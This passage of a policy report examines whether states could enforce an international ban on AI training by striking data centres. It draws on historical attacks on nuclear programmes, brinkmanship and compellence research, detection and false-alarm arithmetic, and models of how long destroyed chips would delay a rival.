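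India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one plan, according to Fuhrmann, but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared foreign condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on India's nuclear sites. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The agreement has survived several crises and a small war, and they still exchange lists of the facilities every January. Mazarr has proposed a similar promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

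### What the statistics show

Historians know most about the crises that left good records, so a handful of cases could mislead. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested which conditions made this more likely.

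Earlier violent conflict between two countries made one much more likely to target the other's weapons programme. The coefficient was 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If earlier conflict made no difference, an estimate that large would appear by chance only about once in 200 times. Another team obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but not a problem with the data. Highly authoritarian states were also more likely to become targets.

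Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred states from attacking. That is hard to reconcile with the reasons American and Indian officials gave for holding back. Perhaps governments afraid enough to consider an attack will risk serious retaliation or condemnation, but not the most severe. A statistical measure of the target's military strength might also miss what mattered most in a particular case, such as the artillery near Seoul.

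In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps used their findings to judge the chances of an attack on Iran. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought several times. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it.

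The attack came thirteen years later, but by then relations had changed. An American drone had killed Iran's most prominent general in 2020, and Iran and Israel had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024. The attack therefore fits their theory better than their forecast. It also shows that a country can become an enemy in the theory's sense quite quickly.

### Whether attacks delayed the weapons

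The bombing of Osirak has a reputation for success because Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it fought the United States in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower, harder technical route, but also led Saddam to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money after the raid. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

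The raid on Syria worked better. Syria had depended on North Korean help for a single reactor and never rebuilt it.

Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that attacks have had mixed results. Some slowed the target's programme, especially when it depended on one site that the attacker could find. France, for instance, refused to help Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid. They expected an attack on Iran to do less, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had the experts to rebuild.

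The lack of visible rebuilding in Iran suggests that the strikes did more damage than expected, at least to the known sites. But the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later, and outsiders now know less about its uranium than they did before. Nobody yet knows whether the attacks will prevent an Iranian bomb or persuade Iran's new leaders to build one.

### Who gets attacked

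The table leaves out raids during wars that had begun for other reasons. "Earlier fighting" means direct fighting between the two countries, and "formal finding" means that an international body had already declared the target in breach.

| Possible attacker and target | Decision | Target had nuclear weapons? | Earlier fighting? | Formal finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Attacked | No | Yes | No |
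| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Attacked | No | Yes | No |
| United States, Britain and Iraq, 2003 | Invaded | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel, United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Attacked | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1950 | Held back | Yes | Very little | No |
| United States and China, 1964 | Held back | No | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Held back | Yes | Yes | No |
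| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Held back | Probably not | Yes | No |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Held back | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | Held back | No | Very little | No |

None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The nearest exception was Israel, whose nuclear centre at Dimona Iraq fired missiles towards and missed during the 1991 war. The pattern is partly explained by timing, since an attack meant to stop a country from getting the bomb has to come before it has one. But the United States also chose not to attack China in 1964 or North Korea in 1994, when neither had a usable nuclear arsenal. The risk of fighting a large army, or of retaliation against a city such as Seoul, was enough to deter it.

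Every country that was attacked had fought its attacker before, but so had most of those that were spared. Earlier fighting therefore helps explain which governments consider an attack more than which ones carry it out.

Formal findings of a breach are more common in the cases where states attacked than in those where they held back, so states may sometimes attack to enforce a treaty. A finding can also help win over allies and supply a legal argument, as in Iraq. But Israel attacked twice without one, and North Korea's breach led to negotiations. The clearest use of force to uphold the rules themselves was the 1993 cruise missile strike on Iraq, which hit one factory in a country that the United States had defeated two years earlier.

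A weak country that broke an AI ban could therefore expect an attack if a stronger enemy felt threatened by its project. A weak country on good terms with the enforcers would probably be safer, whatever the treaty said. Fuhrmann notes that although some suspected Algeria of wanting a bomb, Israel never attacked its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. Enforcement that depended on old hostilities would look arbitrary, and other members might stop supporting it.

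The record includes no attack like the one the United States or China would have to make on the other to enforce a ban. Each can do the other far more harm than China could have done in 1964, when American leaders already thought attacking its nuclear programme was too risky. China now has about 600 nuclear warheads by outside estimates, and the United States has several thousand.

The best reason to expect a different decision over AI is that Robert Johnson's main argument might no longer apply. He thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb because American weapons would still deter its use. A president who believed that a superintelligence would escape everyone's control, or make American weapons useless, could not rely on deterrence. But the president would still have to worry about undiscovered facilities and Chinese retaliation, and would need far more confidence in the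 intelligence agencies than their work in 1964 justified.

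## What an attack on a nuclear-armed state could set off

If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre, or China an American one, the attacker would hope that the other side accepted the loss. If the other side hit back, the attacker would have to threaten something worse. The worst threat available is nuclear war, but that threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would ruin both countries.

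### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known answer to this puzzle in 1960. A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still make one more likely, for example by putting bombers on alert or ordering a blockade. A pilot may then misread an order, or a frightened commander may fire first. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He later compared the two sides to climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

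Suppose an enforcer wants to stop a training run and the violator wants to finish it. They take turns, and each must either give way or take a step with a higher risk of nuclear war than the last. Getting its way is worth 10 to the enforcer and 5 to the violator, and a war is worth −100 to each. Each side takes a step if it would gain on average, assuming the other gives way if the step doesn't start a war. The violator therefore refuses any step with a risk above 4.8 percent (5 ÷ 105), and the enforcer refuses any step above 9.1 percent (10 ÷ 110), but neither knows the other's limit.

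| Step | Whose turn | Risk of war in this step | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enforcer | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | Violator | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | Enforcer | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | Violator | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | Enforcer | 5% | 14% |
| 6 | Violator | 6% | It gives way |

The enforcer wins, but only after running a 14 percent risk of nuclear war, which is more than it would have accepted at the start to guarantee success. It kept going because one more step always seemed likely to be enough and it had already survived the earlier ones.

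Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) applied a model of this kind to the Cuban missile crisis, and their results suggest that the crisis came very close to the brink of nuclear war. They also explain why a leader should make the smallest threat that will work. If the threat fails, the leader may have to carry it out, and the disaster may also happen by accident. In either case, a larger threat would do more harm.

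RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* notes that Schelling's idea assumes a strong possibility that a great war could begin without anyone deciding to start it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that this happened even in 1914. If leaders keep more control than Schelling thought, the early steps are less dangerous but also less frightening. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, argues that human emotions bring chance into a crisis in ways the rational model doesn't account for. In the example, an angry or humiliated leader might take the sixth step even though the arithmetic favors giving way.

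### Who would give way

The enforcer wins in the example because it cares twice as much about the outcome as the violator does. Strategists call this comparison the balance of resolve. An airstrike could reverse the balance, because the violator would then be defending its territory as well as a training run.

Suppose the airstrike is the fifth step, and it triples the value the violator places on prevailing, from 5 to 15. The violator will now accept a risk of up to 13 percent in a single step. The enforcer gives way first, at the eleventh step, by which time the two have run a 43 percent risk of nuclear war.

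An enforcer that cared only about upholding a rule would probably give way much sooner, or never send the bombers. One that expected to die if the training run succeeded would hold out longer. If stopping the run were worth 50 to it, the violator would give way at the fourteenth step, when the total risk had reached 61 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem for MIRI's argument. Leaders convinced of the danger might well outlast a violator who wasn't, but the contest lasts longest, and is most likely to end in war, when both sides care intensely.

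### How often nuclear powers get their way

In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others. They used a database of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

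Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without them. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 percent of the time. After Sechser and Fuhrmann accounted for differences in military strength, past conflict and what was at stake, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was too uncertain to support a conclusion, but they still found no sign that the weapons helped. One of the failures by nuclear-armed challengers was the American and British demand in 1998 that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors.

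They attribute the result partly to the limits of nuclear weapons. Compellence often means making a state hand something over, and a nuclear bomb can destroy a city but can't seize it intact. Using one would also have enormous consequences for the challenger, whose survival is rarely at stake. In principle, leaders could overcome these problems with Schelling's method, but nuclear powers seem reluctant to try it. Nuclear powers staged mobilisations or other shows of force in 78 percent of cases, hardly more than the 74 percent for other states.

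A state enforcing an AI ban would not need to seize anything, and it would threaten to use non-nuclear missiles. The finding still suggests that the enforcer's nuclear arsenal would do little to frighten the violator. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to an American threat, because the target had no nuclear weapons in nearly all the failed attempts that Sechser and Fuhrmann list.

Critics object that comparing success rates can miss an advantage. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, imagined strong states that demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30 percent. If each group succeeds half the time, the strong states still get three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for something similar and found that high-stakes demands, those over territory or a country's leadership, made up 51 percent of nuclear powers' demands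 and 72 percent of other states' demands. This answers part of the objection, although the subject of a demand is a crude measure of how much a state is asking for.

The main reply, in *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024), is that nuclear powers in the database usually gave no hint that they might use nuclear weapons when they threatened another state. Downes and Glaser count only ten real nuclear threats since 1945 that aimed to make a state change course, and judge that three worked at least in part: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, Kennedy's over Cuba, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. In the Cuban case, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared that a conventional war would turn nuclear, and both made concessions. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

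Three successes out of ten are too few to give a reliable rate. Downes and Glaser's explanation of who wins is more useful, and it also appears in the published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026). A government that expects a nuclear threat and enters the crisis anyway has already taken its rival's arsenal into account, so the threat alone will not make it back down. The outcome then depends on what each side learns during the crisis about how much the other cares. If the threat comes as a surprise, the target has to recalculate, and a large nuclear advantage may persuade it to give way.

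Under MIRI's draft agreement, every member would know in advance that a forbidden training run could bring an attack, which should deter many governments from starting one. But a government that started anyway would have expected the threat and decided it could bear the risk, so repeating the threat would achieve little. The enforcers would have to show that they feared the run more than the violator had assumed. Evacuating their own cities, for example, would be persuasive, but it would also look like preparation for nuclear war.

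### Four attacks on nuclear powers

Several nuclear-armed states have come under attack without using their nuclear weapons. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 men. According to Downes and Glaser, Mao Zedong apparently meant only to discourage Soviet provocations on the border. Soviet leaders feared a large-scale invasion and threatened nuclear retaliation. In June they sent bombers east to practise raids on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but China agreed to talk only after news leaked of Moscow's enquiries about attacking the sites themselves. It then refused to make any concessions on the border.

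The island was worth little to either side, and Soviet commanders did not want to fight China's enormous army. Two governments would care much more about a data centre that they expected to decide the future balance of power. It is also worrying that China intended a limited warning but the Soviet Union saw the possible start of a major war.

In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, India discovered Pakistani soldiers on mountain ridges near Kargil, on its side of the line that divides Kashmir. The fighting killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and several hundred Pakistanis. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line, even though crossing it would have made the intruders' supply routes easier to hit. Pakistan claimed that the men were local militants, and withdrew them in July under American pressure. States enforcing an AI ban could not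 stay out of the violator's territory as India did, because the data centre they were attacking would be inside it. They could deny responsibility for sabotage, as Pakistan did for its soldiers, but not for a bombing raid.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. Two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. It said it had hit terrorist camps and spared Pakistan's armed forces. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and within three days the two countries were bombing each other's airbases. One of India's targets, near Rawalpindi, was close to the headquarters of the organisation that guards Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The fighting stopped on 10 May after American diplomats intervened, although India denies that they arranged the ceasefire.

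Both governments told their people they had won, and neither had lost anything vital. A government that had just lost the site of its most important AI project would find it harder to claim victory. It might still play down the loss if it had always insisted that the site served only hospitals and banks.

The attack that most resembles an enforcement strike came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian airbases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. The aircraft hit included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, but Russia retaliated with more of the conventional missiles and drones it was already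 firing at Ukrainian cities.

Conventional attacks deep inside a nuclear power therefore don't always lead to nuclear war, even when they hit part of its nuclear arsenal. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it could deter a nuclear attack as well as before. It was also already at war with Ukraine, so the raid was one attack among thousands. A US strike on a Chinese data centre, by contrast, would break a peace between the world's two strongest countries.

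In all four crises, each side could accept its losses. Enforcers would have the best reason to strike when they thought the training run would decide who dominated the world, or whether anyone survived. If the violator also thought it was about to gain that kind of power, it would have the most to fight for. If it thought the run was an ordinary commercial project, it might accept the loss, but then the enforcers' fears would more likely be exaggerated. The strikes that seem most worthwhile are therefore among the most likely to escalate.

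The method of attack could also provoke a nuclear response. Bombers heading for a data centre far inland might first have to destroy radars, air defences and command posts. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that China could mistake a conventional American campaign for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, and might then consider using them before it lost them. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but it might break that promise if it thought it was about to be disarmed. A few long-range missiles would look less threatening than a bombing campaign, if they were enough to destroy the data centre.

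### Whether cyberattacks are safer

A cyberattack avoids much of this danger, and people seem to react to one more calmly. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were much less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. Kreps and Schneider compared this reluctance to a firebreak, a gap cleared to stop a fire from spreading.

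Other experiments support the same conclusion. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes one in which 800 people chose how to respond in a simulated crisis. About 52 percent tried to calm the situation, 30 percent chose mild diplomatic or economic pressure, and 18 percent preferred to escalate. Ordinary respondents may behave differently from presidents, and nobody told them that the attack had ended their country's chance to lead the world.

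Part of the difference comes from doubt about who is responsible. War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out that victims struggle to identify a cyberattacker quickly and confidently, and that cyberattacks usually destroy less than bombs do. A government that isn't sure who attacked it has a reason to wait. It can also avoid public demands for revenge by keeping the damage secret. In an AI crisis, however, the victim would probably have a good idea who was responsible, because the enforcers would have spent months demanding that the training run stop.

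Cyberweapons can also make their owners too bold. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players in which cyberattacks could affect nuclear forces. Players who were confident in their cyberweapons became more aggressive towards the other side's nuclear forces. They posed a greater danger than players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable, who did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Enforcers who were sure they could quietly disable a data centre might likewise start a confrontation they would otherwise have avoided. If the cyberattack failed, they would have to choose between firing missiles and backing down.

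### Iran's attacks on data centres in 2026

Data centres have already become targets in a conventional war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

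Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to identify the site's role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Amazon would not comment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, including to run an AI model for some intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether the attacks interrupted this use. When the same company serves banks and armies, an attacker can nearly always claim that its data centres are military targets.

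The strikes started fires and cut power, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage. A second site in Bahrain suffered damage in April. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon said in September it still could not restore service in Bahrain or parts of the Emirates. Amazon also said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that its Bahraini customers had not moved in time.

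Iran has continued to make threats. In late March its Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies as possible targets, among them large American technology companies and G42, the Emirati firm leading construction of a huge AI campus. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of helping its enemies.

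Work has nonetheless continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf. Emirati officials have discussed building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. They are also considering spreading the AI campus across the country. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to give up these precautions, but few are likely to agree after the attacks in the Gulf.

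The attacks show that a government at war will hit commercial data centres and that cheap drones can put them out of action. They are much weaker evidence of what would follow a strike on China or the United States. Neither Bahrain nor the Emirates has nuclear weapons, and Iran was retaliating against countries it associated with its enemies, not trying to stop an AI project. The Emirates alone faced more than 2,800 Iranian drones and missiles, so any response to the few that hit Amazon cannot be separated from the response to the rest.

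### A crisis over Taiwan

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. Like those who doubt the risk of war, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". But they think either might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems are visibly improving themselves very fast.

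They also expect AI to make any crisis harder to manage. Governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to measure an AI system's abilities, so each side might overestimate its chances in a war. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Leaders short of time might rely too heavily on advice from AI, or let it make military decisions.

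Such a crisis could most easily become a war over Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States has long hinted that it might defend it, and the island's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in fighting.

An attack meant to enforce a ban could start a wider war. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre while Chinese warships were exercising around Taiwan, commanders in Beijing might assume that the war over the island had begun. Even in a calmer month, China could retaliate by blockading Taiwan instead of attacking American soil. An American president who had meant to destroy only one building would then have to decide whether to send the navy to break the blockade.

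## Whether a breach would be seen in time and how much delay a strike would buy

A president willing to risk such a war would still want to know that the breach was real and that destroying the data centre would delay the project long enough to matter. The violator's leaders would make the same estimates. If they could hide the training run until it finished, or replace the lost chips within months, they would have little to fear even from an enforcer certain to strike.

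### What outsiders can see

Satellites can find a large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving hospitals. They also can't detect a better algorithm, which may exist only in a few researchers' files.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this undermines MAIM, since a government can't time its sabotage if it doesn't know how far its rival has got. Intelligence agencies would naturally count chips and data centres, but new algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of training data might matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than the leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

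Arnold expects both false alarms and missed breaches. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new kind of model. Progress could come in sudden spurts, and a dozen or more companies might be working at many sites. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false reports that its research was going badly. Spying more closely could make matters worse, because agents who monitor a rival's research are well placed to steal it, and the rival can't tell whether that is why they came.

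The problem also affects plans that don't rely on MAIM. David Abecassis's critique for MIRI, *Refining MAIM* (2025), identifies a key assumption, that rivals can detect and interrupt AI progress early enough to prevent superintelligence. Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes depends on the same assumption. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable" and wants the US government to track the inputs to AI research and how well the leading systems perform.

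Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this objection, as they do to others about MAIM, by blaming the race itself. They propose starting with espionage and later adding inspections and chips that report their location. They doubt that governments would accept such intrusion without a strong reason, but think the threat of sabotage could be one.

States would be just as poorly informed without MAIM, which is a fair defence of it against the alternative of an unregulated race. That defence is less useful to a president deciding whether to act on a doubtful intelligence report. Inspections would help him, and a treaty would already have them in place. An inspector counting operations would have noticed that DeepSeek-R1 exceeded MIRI's limit, however little it cost. But a violator can expel the inspectors, and the enforcers would then have to rely on satellites and spies again.

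### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate monitoring system would produce many false alarms if breaches were rare. Suppose a ban covers 1,000 data centres, of which 20, or 2 percent, are in breach. The system catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 violators, but also 49 of the 980 innocent sites. Bayes' rule, which combines the accuracy of a test with how common the thing it tests for is, gives the chance that an alarm is right:

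(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 27 percent.

Nearly three in four alarms are false, and that share rises as fewer sites breach the ban. If only two sites in 1,000 were in breach, less than 4 percent of alarms would be correct.

The enforcers could wait for a second alarm from a different source. If that source were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, 87 percent of the sites that set off both alarms would be in breach. But about four of the 20 violators would escape, instead of two, and the second check would take time. The errors might also not be independent, since a hospital system's sudden demand for computing could raise both the electricity use that a satellite detects and the chip activity that a meter records.

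These figures can be used in section 4's calculation for a strike. Suppose a forbidden run has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The president should then put the danger from the site at about 5 percent after one alarm and about 17 percent after two. If a strike carries a 10 percent risk of war and removes half the danger, it is justified only when the danger exceeds 2 percent, if he thinks the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the war, or 20 percent, if he thinks they would be equally bad. The second alarm therefore doesn't change his decision in either case. If he thinks the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, he would strike after the first alarm, even though it was probably false, and if he thinks they would be equally bad, he would not strike even after both.

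Some breaches would never produce clear evidence. A reader commenting on *additional research for plan a*, a post about AI 2040, quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a Chinese effort begun a year before a deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence". The group says it is very uncertain about secret projects. Its estimate does not rule out ambiguous evidence, which is probably what a president would have.

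### How much proof is enough

Leaders can use statistics to learn how often an alarm is wrong, but they must decide for themselves how much error to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

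American opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Supporters reasonably replied that digging the cavity and hiding the work would be very difficult. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents of a treaty presenting every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that nobody could verify compliance.

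Leaders who want to act can just as easily lower the standard of proof, as the American and British governments did in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. To estimate its chance of being attacked, a government thinking of cheating therefore has to consider how accurate the inspectors' instruments are and also guess how much proof the president will want. The president may not know that himself until the crisis comes. Stokes suggests that American agencies decide in advance what intelligence would justify an attack. This would reduce the uncertainty, but a president could still overrule them.

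More intrusive monitoring may expose military secrets, because inspectors who learn enough to identify a training run may also learn which data centres do military work and how quickly the country could mobilise its chips. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and sceptics in the other country demand still more access. He suggests designing systems that reveal whether a site complies and as little else as possible, and having both countries test them together before they negotiate. A group of scientists spent two decades on that kind of work for nuclear tests, which is longer than AI negotiators are likely to have.

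### Whether the warning would come in time

Daley adds that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after the violator has trained and copied the model can report what happened but cannot warn enforcers in time to stop it. Bombing the data centre would not destroy the copies. To prevent the model from existing, enforcers would have to confirm the breach, choose a response and carry it out before the run finished.

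The time available to detect and stop a breach could shrink during a pause even if nobody cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. One starts six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would make most of its early progress by copying the leader and have less to copy as it got closer. With the extra chips, it would need only 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the work would be in time if it began on the first day, but too late if it began a year later. The enforcers in the case that opened this report spent six months on protests and sanctions, which is longer than the lagging country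 would need to catch up if it started after two years.

Gan also shows that inspectors don't have to catch most cheats to deter them. In his example, each country values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If the inspectors find the advance in time, the other country resumes its own research and both are back in the race. With a 32 percent chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth no more than complying:

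0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Enforcement that failed this often might be tolerable if cheating brought only a temporary lead, but it would be a very poor safeguard against a superintelligence that nobody could control, because one success would be enough to create it.

The shorter the time to respond, the more the two countries must spend on monitoring. Under Gan's assumptions, the cost exceeds the benefits of the pause after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. His numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for the United States and China. The response he considers, resuming research, is also much milder than a strike. It does not risk immediate war, and a government could order it on weaker evidence. A ban that stopped the production of new chips would remove the main reason the time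 to respond shrinks, though better training methods could still shorten it.

### How destroyed chips become delay

Suppose the warning comes in time and the president orders the strike. A researcher Delaney mentored has modelled how long the United States or China would take to recover from losing a large part of its AI compute.

The model starts with the "effective compute" needed to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective compute counts better methods as well as chips, so halving the operations needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the chips. The researcher then projects how much compute each country will have, using a forecast of world growth by Romeo Dean, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*. China's share of the world total starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack as the United States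 tightens its chip controls. Methods improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. The researcher then removes some of the chips and runs the projection again. The delay is the difference between the dates at which the country reaches the milestone in the two runs.

Destroying between half and 90 percent of a country's existing chips caused little delay, because each year's new chips outnumber all those installed before. Stopping chip production caused a much longer delay, but mainly if it happened early, before the country had installed the chips it needed. Continuing to destroy new data centres as they opened caused the longest delay, but would mean a long war.

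The attacked government could also take over the surviving chips and give them to its best company. The researcher assumes it could gather 90 percent of them and use them all for AI research. Suppose the leading company has 20 percent of the country's compute and spends half of it on research and the rest on serving customers, so its research gets 10 percent of the national total. If an attack destroys 90 percent of every company's chips and the government hands over nine-tenths of what is left, the research gets 9 percent of the old total, almost as much as before. If the attack destroys only 70 percent, the research gets 27 percent, and the attack speeds up the project.

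The researcher suggests treating an attack as a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years in any scenario. To succeed, an attack would have to reach dozens of sites, and the researcher thinks a Chinese attack on the United States would be close to infeasible. It would also hurt China's own chip supply, since China still depends heavily on American designs.

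### Checking the model against 2026 figures

AI compute seems to be growing faster than Dean expected. In his best-known forecast, from April 2025, he predicted that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that compute had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and Gan assumes fourfold growth. The table shows how the growth rate affects the delay a strike would buy, assuming that the attack destroys 90 percent of a country's chips and the country keeps building new ones as planned.

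| Yearly growth in compute | Time to regain the old total | Behind schedule after one year | Behind schedule after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 3.3-fold | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 4-fold | 5.6 months | 2.2 months | 0.5 months |

This arithmetic covers only the number of chips and leaves out the research the country would have done in the meantime. It still suggests that a single attack on existing chips would cause a shorter delay in 2026 than under the older forecast.

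Assuming that the country keeps building favours the defender. Investors might refuse to fund new data centres that could be bombed, and insurers might refuse to cover them, although a frightened government could pay instead. Work on AI projects in the Gulf has continued since Iran's attacks, but the attacks damaged only a few sites.

Algorithmic progress is harder to check. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI's drafters cite, better methods alone would make up for losing 90 percent of the chips in about two years. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that many past gains appear mainly in very large training runs. A country reduced to a tenth of its chips might therefore benefit less from the same discoveries, which would lengthen the delay. The delay could instead be shorter if AI systems take over more of the research and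 progress becomes faster than the historical rate.

The model also describes an open race. Under a ban that had closed the chip factories, the violator could not replace lost chips until it had reopened the factories, so a strike might delay it by several more years. Under Plan A, which lets compute grow enormously, the violator would have huge factories ready to make more chips. MIRI's stricter ban would therefore make a strike more useful. It would also make a large breach easier to see.

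### Using the delay

The calculation in section 4 depends on what share of the danger a strike would remove. Because the violator can finish the project later, a delay reduces the danger only if something changes in the meantime, such as a new government, a method of controlling superintelligence, or an agreement. If a two-year delay gave a 30 percent chance of such a change, the strike would remove about 30 percent of the danger. With a 10 percent risk of war, a president who thought the catastrophe ten times as bad as the war would need to put the chance of catastrophe above 3.3 percent to justify the strike. If he thought the two equally bad, he would need to put it above 33 percent.

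If nothing changed, he would have to strike again. The next table shows the total risk of holding a project back for ten years if each strike has a separate 10 percent chance of starting the war.

| Delay from each strike | Strikes needed | Total chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 65% |
| 2 years | 5 | 41% |
| 5 years | 2 | 19% |

In reality, the risk would probably rise with each attack, as the victim prepared to hit back. The halt MIRI proposes might also have to last for decades. Bombing could not sustain a ban against a great power determined to break it unless the delays were at the top of the model's range. A president might still strike once to gain time for a deal.

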